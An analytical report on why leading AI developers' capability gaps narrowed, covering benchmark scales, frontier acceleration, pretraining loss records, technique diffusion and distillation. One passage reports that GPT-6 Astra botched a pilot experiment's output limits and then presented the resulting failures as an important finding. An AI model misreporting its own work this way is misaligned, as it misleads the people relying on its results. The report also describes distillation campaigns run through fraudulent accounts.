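The logistic curve behind the ECI determines how large a gain in capability each rise in score represents. On this curve, a rise from 98.2% to 99.3% represents as large a gain as a rise from 50% to 73%. On a straight line, the first gain would be about a twentieth the size of the second. Lewis notes that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at both ends, and that the two accounted for nearly the same share of the variation in scores, 86% and 87%. The data therefore give little reason to prefer one set of units over the other.

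Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters fairly little, because the ECI closely follows the simple rank order of models. A change in the tests could matter more. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, and many of them cover maths, coding and reasoning, where newer models are strong. Some of the ECI's faster rise since 2024 could come from the change in tests, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. If the ECI's units have changed, Epoch's average score gap for open-weight models up to 2025 is not strictly comparable with its average for 2026.

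Time horizons are measured in real units, but those units are hours of work, not capability. METR's estimate rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. Lewis observes that if capability grew in proportion to the horizon, this one update would be a greater advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

Epoch, by contrast, treats equal steps on the ECI as equal steps in capability. Lewis's objection seems right for any claim about the size of a gap in capability in general, but it is weaker when the comparison has a specific purpose. A company that pays for hours of work has good reason to compare models in hours, and Lewis accepts that economic value is perhaps the least bad measure.

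### Two models that tie on an index and differ at work

Even an index that treats every benchmark fairly averages over different skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. The overall scores also change. In October, Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166, and that two-point difference from Lee's score is as large as the overall gap Lee reported between the models.

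Epoch has also tested models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff grade the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that, of their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65% but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the ECI.

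Ordinary benchmarks can miss the kind of mistake that loses marks here. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements does not mean being 65% of the way to automation, since the remaining requirements may be the hardest. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are level again when measured by finished tasks, because neither met the employee standard on any task.

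The 17 points come from a small set of tasks at one organisation (11 in the October round), so they are weak evidence that Anthropic leads in general. Another test based on professional work had a different winner. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, although they judged it poor at software engineering. A near-tie on a general index can evidently hide sizeable differences in particular jobs, in either direction.

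### How much of the convergence the measures could explain

The 100% ceiling could explain all of the convergence in percentage scores on an ageing benchmark. The gap fell from 23 points to one while the distance stayed constant at one unit, so a narrowing gap between two scores above 90% is almost no evidence that a follower has caught up.

The Arena is harder to judge. Easy questions alone could explain why the gap shrank from OpenAI's 205-point lead in early 2023 to the 22 points between first and fourth in March 2026, if only about one question in eight still showed a difference between the models. That is an extreme assumption, and Meta's rating still rose a lot once it released better models. But in November the gap between first and fourth was about twice as large in web development as in chat, as one would expect if many chat questions are too easy.

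Stretching or squeezing the scale changes two models' scores but not the true lag between them. They still reach a given level on the same dates, provided the new scale ranks all models in the same order. A ceiling, an arbitrary zero or unequal units therefore can't explain why leads on the ECI have become so much shorter since GPT-4, though more frequent releases might.

Measured lags are less reliable because noise and tuning affect the dates themselves. If a follower counts as having caught up once a test shows no clear difference between it and the leader, a noisier test makes the catch-up date earlier. Tuning to public questions also makes it earlier, which may partly explain why open-weight models lag less on public tests than on private ones. Either effect can make a lag look too short in any given year, but it would make the lag appear to shrink only if the noise or tuning increased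 from year to year.

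## First explanation: progress at the frontier is slowing

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng 2026) explains the scaling law for pretraining loss, under which each improvement takes more compute than the last. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues use, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss that can still be removed. If that removable loss starts at 1.00, three tenfold increases bring it down to 0.70, 0.49 and 0.34. The third increase adds a hundred times as much compute as the first but lowers the loss by only half as much.

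If a follower always trains with a tenth of the leader's compute, its distance from the leader therefore shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21 and then to 0.15, even if it gets no better at its work. Research may follow the same pattern if developers find the easy improvements first.

If this is why the developers converged, the frontier should have moved more slowly in recent years than it did around 2023.

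### The case for a plateau in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Model scores from the year after GPT-4's release give that view some support. In the data behind an Epoch AI analysis of the ECI, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the best model 13 months later, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 127.3.

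GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, became the standard example. It was the company's largest model at the time, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned at the launch that it would not "crush benchmarks". It scored 137.2 on the ECI, five points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. o1 is a *reasoning model*, trained through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

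GPT-4.5 compares better with GPT-4o, which is also not a reasoning model. The last version of GPT-4o scored 129.8, about seven points below the larger GPT-4.5. More pretraining still helped, but reinforcement learning had become the better way to improve a model.

By August 2025 the argument had become more modest. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted that several developers had trained models with far more compute than GPT-4 and that none of these had brought a very large jump. He still judged progress to be somewhat faster than the historical rate. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days over the longer run.

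The sceptics were wrong about the frontier as a whole, but figures OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest they were largely right about pretraining at that company. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's base models, apart from GPT-4.5, improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

### How fast the frontier has moved

Epoch AI tested whether frontier progress had changed speed, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new record on the ECI, then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

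The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could have come at any point between March 2023 and August 2024. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines fit better than one in 80 to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. Epoch did not test a curve that steepens gradually, so the sudden break is less certain than the rise in speed.

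The faster pace seems to have lasted through 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about nine and a half months later, a rate of 15 points a year.

Time horizons show a similar trend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that they double about every 3.6 months. That is about half METR's original estimate of the doubling time and close to its estimate for 2024 and 2025 models, so the faster pace has held. When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

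In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculated that the old trend would have brought the frontier to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra had forecast 24 hours in January, to allow for a faster recent pace, but by March already thought that was much too low.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

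A more serious objection is that the time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed most of that easier range in 2024, so some of that year's apparent speed-up may come from the scale. The doublings since early 2025 happened above that range, where the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular.

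Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player must discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment but frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

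These scores are percentages on a test that developers could tune for, so they are a poor guide to how much faster the frontier is moving. They are still hard to reconcile with a frontier that has stalled.

METR also looked for diminishing returns in Anthropic's internal data. It saw no strong ones and concluded that the company's capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

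The scores that METR could publish also have a milder interpretation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted them and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well, which would still mean that Anthropic sped up.

### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the scaling law implies that pretraining loss should fall by less each year.

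OpenAI's progress, measured by loss, has sped up. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to the released models and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of both companies' figures, puts that factor between about 4 and 10. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November has a loss of 0.732.

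Anthropic's curve has steepened much less. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) to Claude Fable 5.2 in November (0.237), it fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year. The recent rate reaches 0.043 a year, a little over twice the early one, only if Anthropic's best unreleased model (0.225) is included.

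The losses can be used to compare each company's recent pace with its own past, but not to compare the companies with each other. The two companies tested on different text, so a loss of 0.237 next to one of 0.761 doesn't mean that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well. Loss per token also depends on how long the tokens are. If two models give a passage the same overall probability, but one uses three-character tokens and the other six-character tokens, the second makes half as many predictions and its loss per token is twice as high.

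The same problem could affect OpenAI's own curve. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, the curve understates progress in the flat years and exaggerates the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned the curve because newer models train on more code, which could inflate their results on OpenAI's test, since the test consists of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found little sign of this in open-weight models, whose results were much the same on code and web text.

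The table shows how far capability can differ between models with similar loss, using figures from Kaplan's article as 机器之心 reports them. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which is not interchangeable with Epoch's.

| Model | Loss, on its own company's scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
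| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than ten points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

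Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Capability rose by 6.9 ECI points a year among models with equal loss, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier. About half of the progress (95% interval 35 to 75%) therefore came from something other than better prediction of text. This share may be different for closed models.

That makes it less surprising that the ECI did not speed up along with OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesizes that another reason is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes the note). Loss doesn't measure that skill, while most capability tests reward it.

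### Where progress may still be slowing

The acceleration may be confined to some kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and all three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. It found no acceleration in the fourth, WeirdML, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that test and could easily have missed a change.

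Tasks that need judgement are harder to train for. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are evidence that models are weak at such tasks, but not that progress is slowing, because nobody has tracked performance on them for long enough to know the trend.

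Progress at the frontier seems to have slowed on the Arena's chat ranking. The top rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, about 90 points a year, and then to 1,527 in November, about 36 points a year. Changes in how Arena computes its ratings could explain some of the difference. But the gap between the first and fourth companies widened between March and November, whereas a slowdown at the frontier should have narrowed it.

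Each gain may also be taking more compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, roughly eight times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Grok 4 scored 147.4, and GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150. The estimate for GPT-5 could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and xAI may have used its compute less efficiently.

Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. But the figure for a single training run leaves out the experiments and artificial training data behind it, which also take a great deal of compute. The total compute needed for each gain could be rising even if the final run needs less.

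OpenAI's loss record plots loss against dates, so it can't show whether the company is getting less improvement from each unit of training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as proof that pretraining still works, but would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead.

A slowdown could also be coming. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the fall in loss was a one-time gain from delayed progress.

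Reinforcement learning may offer a similar one-time gain. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold just by raising the share to half. After that, the amount can grow little faster than total training compute, and if the total also stops growing, further gains would have to come from better methods. Pachocki expects plenty of those, and thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

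### Why the gap shrank although the frontier sped up

Slower progress may explain some of the narrowing in the year after GPT-4. The released frontier rose by only about 1.5 ECI points between March 2023 and April 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus caught up with GPT-4 during that time.

Slowing progress can't explain what happened next. With the frontier moving nearly twice as fast, the score gap could shrink only if the lag fell by nearly half or more. By Epoch AI's scores, another company took eleven and a half months to match GPT-4. OpenAI set eight further records between April 2024 and October 2025, and the wait for another company to match each one ranged from 11 days to just over five months, with a median of about three months.

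When the frontier was advancing by 8.3 points a year, a lag of eleven and a half months meant a gap of about eight points. It now advances by 15.5 points a year, so a lag of three months means a gap of about four points. If the lag had not changed, the faster pace would have widened the gap to almost 15 points. The scores are uncertain by several points, especially GPT-4's, but an error in one or two of them would not raise the median lag from three months to a year.

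Anthropic's record suggests how a follower can catch up with a leader that is not slowing down. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024 by the blogger nostalgebraist) separated the ECI trends of OpenAI and Anthropic and found that each company's rate of progress had roughly doubled once. OpenAI's doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's rate before its acceleration was slightly higher than OpenAI's before its own, and the same was true of their rates afterwards, so Anthropic caught up.

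## Second explanation: techniques spread faster between developers

If a leader's methods reach its rivals sooner, they can catch up even when the leader isn't slowing down. This would explain why rivals took eleven and a half months to match GPT-4 but typically only about three to match OpenAI's later records. Techniques do spread between developers within months, by several routes, but it is harder to show that they spread faster now than in 2023.

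### Papers, open weights and new employees

A published paper describes a method and usually reports experiments that show how much it helps. Rivals can read it the same day, although they may take years to trust the method enough to use it in a large model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 listed for DeepSeek-V3. The true share of borrowed ideas may be higher, because developers are more likely to cite their own work.

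Secrecy keeps techniques from spreading this way. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, hardware and methods, partly because of competition.

An open-weight release lets rivals run, study and further train a finished model from the first day, though they usually don't get the training data or code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of key open-weight models. Meta and the French company Mistral made six of the eight from 2023 and 2024, while Chinese developers made five of the six from 2025. Much of this transfer now goes from Chinese to American developers. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese models. The leading closed developers don't release their best weights, so their newest methods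 don't spread this way.

Employees who change jobs bring knowledge that papers omit, such as which experiments failed and which settings matter. A new employer can benefit within weeks. Confidentiality agreements and notice periods slow this down, but California, where most of the American developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. In mid-2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new AI group. Meta then climbed the Arena's ratings in 2026, but it also spent heavily on computing, so the hires may explain only part of the rise.

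### What a rival's product reveals

Developers can learn from a competitor's product without copying its answers. They can see which tasks it does well, how long it works before replying and which tools it uses, then guess how the competitor trained it. They can start on the day of release, though the leader can slow this by delaying the release or hiding the model's reasoning.

Sometimes just knowing that a method works helps rivals reproduce it faster. Suppose ten approaches look promising, each takes a month to test and only one works. A developer that tests them in random order needs five and a half months on average, while a rival that knows which one worked needs one month. Announcements seldom reveal that much, but in September 2024 OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason before answering. From then on every competitor knew where to look, which OpenAI could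 have prevented only by keeping the result secret.

### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model can give them some of its skills without repeating the research. Written-out reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the steps behind an answer, so American developers hide much of it and followers try to extract it.

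In a memo of 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Distillation can be very fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

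Later accusations involved far larger numbers. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had carried out nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million. Anthropic also reported that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, shown those customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved some of the exchanges for training. Better detection may account for some of the increase in reported exchanges.

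Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a stronger claim that month in their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They described distillation as the core of AI development at six Chinese companies and judged that it significantly shortens development. But as EconoTimes noted in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's quantify how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. That contribution can't be calculated from the number of exchanges, because nobody outside the companies knows how much a million exchanges improves a model. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

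The accusers also have interests at stake, since Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian rightly pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic accepts this, but the point doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

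Banning accounts has had limited success. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing those it lost. Followers can also buy saved conversations from third parties, a practice Martindale considers harder to stop than direct attacks. Keeping a model from the public is the surest defence. As of September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is generally available.

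Distillation may also narrow the gap in test scores more than the gap in ability. In a White House memo, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distilled models could appear to match American ones on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. If Kratsios is right, distillation could be another reason open-weight models trail by less on public tests than on private ones.

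### A model of a follower that learns from the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper about agreements to pause AI development, assumes that a follower advances in two ways. It does research of its own, and it also picks up a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If *r*<sub>F</sub> is the follower's own research in points a year, *G* is the score gap and *d* is the rate of diffusion, then

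$$\text{follower's gain per year} = r_F + d\,G$$

A wider gap leaves the follower more to learn, so it speeds up until it gains as many points a year as the leader, *r*<sub>L</sub>. From then on the gap stays the same:

$$G^* = \frac{r_L-r_F}{d}, \qquad \text{lag} = \frac{G^*}{r_L} = \frac{1}{d}\left(1-\frac{r_F}{r_L}\right)$$

If a leader's research adds 16 points a year, a follower's own research adds 8, and *d* is 1, the gap settles at 8 points. At that gap, the follower gains 8 points a year from its own research and 8 from the leader. The leader gains 8 points in half a year, so the lag is six months. If both companies' research doubles in speed, the gap doubles to 16 points but the lag stays at six months. The lag is therefore a better sign of diffusion than the score gap.

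Gan also works out how long the follower would need to catch a leader that stopped completely. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, which leaves the follower increasingly dependent on its own research:

$$\text{catch-up time} = \frac{1}{d}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{d\,G}{r_F}\right)$$

The table applies both formulas to illustrative values.

| Leader's research (points a year) | Follower's own research (points a year) | *d* | Score gap | Lag | Time to catch a leader that stops |
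|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 1 | 8 points | 6 months | 8.3 months |
| 32 | 16 | 1 | 16 points | 6 months | 8.3 months |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 4 points | 3 months | 4.2 months |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 4 points | 3 months | 3.5 months |

The lag is still an imperfect sign of diffusion. It falls from six months to three if *d* doubles, or if the follower's own research rises from 8 points a year to 12. The real data are ambiguous in the same way. If the follower's own research ran at half the leader's speed when the lag was eleven and a half months, the lag could have fallen to three months either because diffusion became almost four times as fast or because the follower's own research rose to about 87% of the leader's speed. We can't tell which from scores alone, because a company's measured progress combines what it discovered with what it learned from others.

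In Gan's main example, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it follows largely from assuming that the follower trails by six months and would need twelve to catch a leader that stopped. In a simpler version of the calculation that keeps the twelve months fixed, the share is 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

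### How much compute a new technique needs

If Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations is a fair guide, a follower with few chips can still do a good deal of its own research. Barnett estimated how many operations each innovation's original experiments took and how fast the hardware was. A cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. So would a limit of eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that large developers use by the thousand.

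The two caps rule out different kinds of work. ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run over many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop but needed hardware about six times as fast as eight H100s. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, would have fit easily within the hardware limit, since its inventors trained every model in their paper on a single machine with eight older chips.

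However, the number of operations an innovation requires has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that required a negligible number. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, which large followers have but small ones may not.

The estimates cover only the experiments that researchers published. They exclude failed attempts and most of the later work of checking that a method still helps in a much larger model. The catalogue also leaves out the closed developers' secret methods and everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since 2024. A follower that has invented a technique may still lack the chips to make full use of it.

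### Timing two catch-ups

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025. R1 was soon within five points of o1 on the Arena. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses a stricter measure, a combined score for that period's tests. On that score, the original R1 was 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in late May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

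It is unclear how much of this was distillation. The American agencies say DeepSeek distilled several models to train R1 and V3, but most of the models they name are too recent to have contributed to the original R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, for example, came out after R1, in February and August 2025, so they could only have helped with later versions. OpenAI's o1 isn't on the list. The published evidence fits at least as well with DeepSeek learning from o1 that reinforcement learning worked, and then developing its own way to do it.

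Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5, two months later. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows Fable 5 still ahead of all other closed models on the Artificial Analysis index on 17 June. By 21 August, Cloutier and colleagues considered it debatable whether Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and scored roughly the same on the ECI as Fable 5's successor. A rival therefore matched Mythos Preview between two and five months after its launch. The gap was at most a little over six months if counted from February, when Anthropic's staff got access.

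For the first two of those months, the public couldn't use any model of that strength, so OpenAI had little chance to study one closely. It had probably already started most of the necessary work. A short lag can mean that two companies were working on similar ideas at the same time while learning little from each other.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, may score higher than Fable 5 on the combined score that Cloutier and colleagues use, although they still prefer Fable for their daily work. On the ECI, Kimi K3 ranks well below Mythos Preview. The American agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. The two models launched only about five weeks apart, so that data can have affected only the last stages of training.

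### Gaps that open with each new training method

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between closed and open-weight models widens and narrows in cycles. A leading developer finds a new way to train models and jumps ahead. Its rivals work out the method, copy it and close the gap, until another new method reopens it. Cloutier and colleagues distinguish three periods, each with its own set of tests. The table lists the catch-ups they timed. They give no figure for the first catch-up, which they count from OpenAI's release of GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023.

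| Period | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up pretraining | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The time to catch up roughly halved with each period, a pattern Cloutier and colleagues call "remarkably consistent". But three periods are not many, and the result depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and if we count from GPT-5.2, the time fell by less than a third, from 8.5 months to 6.

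They also doubt that followers only seem faster because American companies now spend longer on safety tests before release. They point out that OpenAI held GPT-4 back for 218 days after training, while Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after finishing Mythos, if training ended in mid-February.

The number of followers has also grown, which alone can shorten the time until one of them catches up. Suppose each follower takes 4 to 16 months to copy a new method, with every length equally likely. On average, the fastest of two followers will take 8 months and the fastest of six will take less than 6, even though no company has become faster.

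If progress moves in cycles, comparing lags from two arbitrary dates is misleading. DeepSeek-R1 came out early in the reasoning period, when OpenAI had released only its first reasoning models. A longer lag a year later could mean that followers had become slower, or only that the leaders had moved on to a new method.

### Whether diffusion has sped up

Fast diffusion keeps a follower close to the leader, but the lag shrinks only if diffusion gets faster or the follower's own research improves relative to the leader's. The lag among the leading companies fell sharply after GPT-4, and more frequent releases could explain part of the drop. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 213 days on average in the first of the three periods and every 51 days in the latest. A company that reaches a new level at a random point between releases waits, on average,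 half the interval before anyone can see it. At those rates the average wait falls from 107 days to 26, which would account for almost three months of the eight-and-a-half-month drop in the lag.

The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models have moved closer to closed models since early 2025. Epoch's results on both public and private tests suggest that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since, but yaroslavvb finds that it has shrunk. For each record-setting open-weight model, yaroslavvb looked up when a closed model had first scored as well on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 to 3.4 months for the 2026 models.

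Their choice of dates may explain much of the disagreement. DeepSeek-V3 was the worst case on record, and R1 followed only a month later. yaroslavvb also measures the lag on release days, when it is shortest. If followers release a model every three months and each is three months behind at release, the lag grows to six months before the next release and averages four and a half. The index's emphasis on agent and coding tasks also favours recent Chinese models.

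Leading developers have also become more guarded. They hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. The amount of distillation Anthropic reported rose steeply during 2026, but open-weight models' lag did not clearly shorten. Distillation may have become less effective per exchange, or followers may have needed more of it to keep up.

The measured American lead over China widened again in late 2026, partly because the tests changed. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed the index in late October, adding more private tests, and the same Kimi model fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one. 祁 thinks American efforts to limit diffusion may force followers to rely more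 on their own research.

 tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish between capabilities that Chinese developers build at home and those they derive from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, returning researchers and other routes. They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and American companies could do something about it. Even a successful block would take time to show up in the scores. In the example with a six-month lag, suppose distillation supplies half of the diffusion and the leader shuts it off completely, so that *d* drops from 1 to 0.5. The lag would eventually double to twelve months, but after the first year it would have reached only about eight.

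## Third explanation: developers face the same limits on chips, power and data

Developers could stay level even if they learned nothing from one another. They all need chips, electricity, training data and money, and they get many of these from the same few suppliers. A faster chip helps every company that can pay for it within months of its release, and a shortage of memory or power delays them all.

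These limits can explain a close race only if capability depends mainly on these inputs and the companies have similar amounts of them. They can explain why the race has become closer since 2023 only if those amounts have also become more equal.

### Chips and memory

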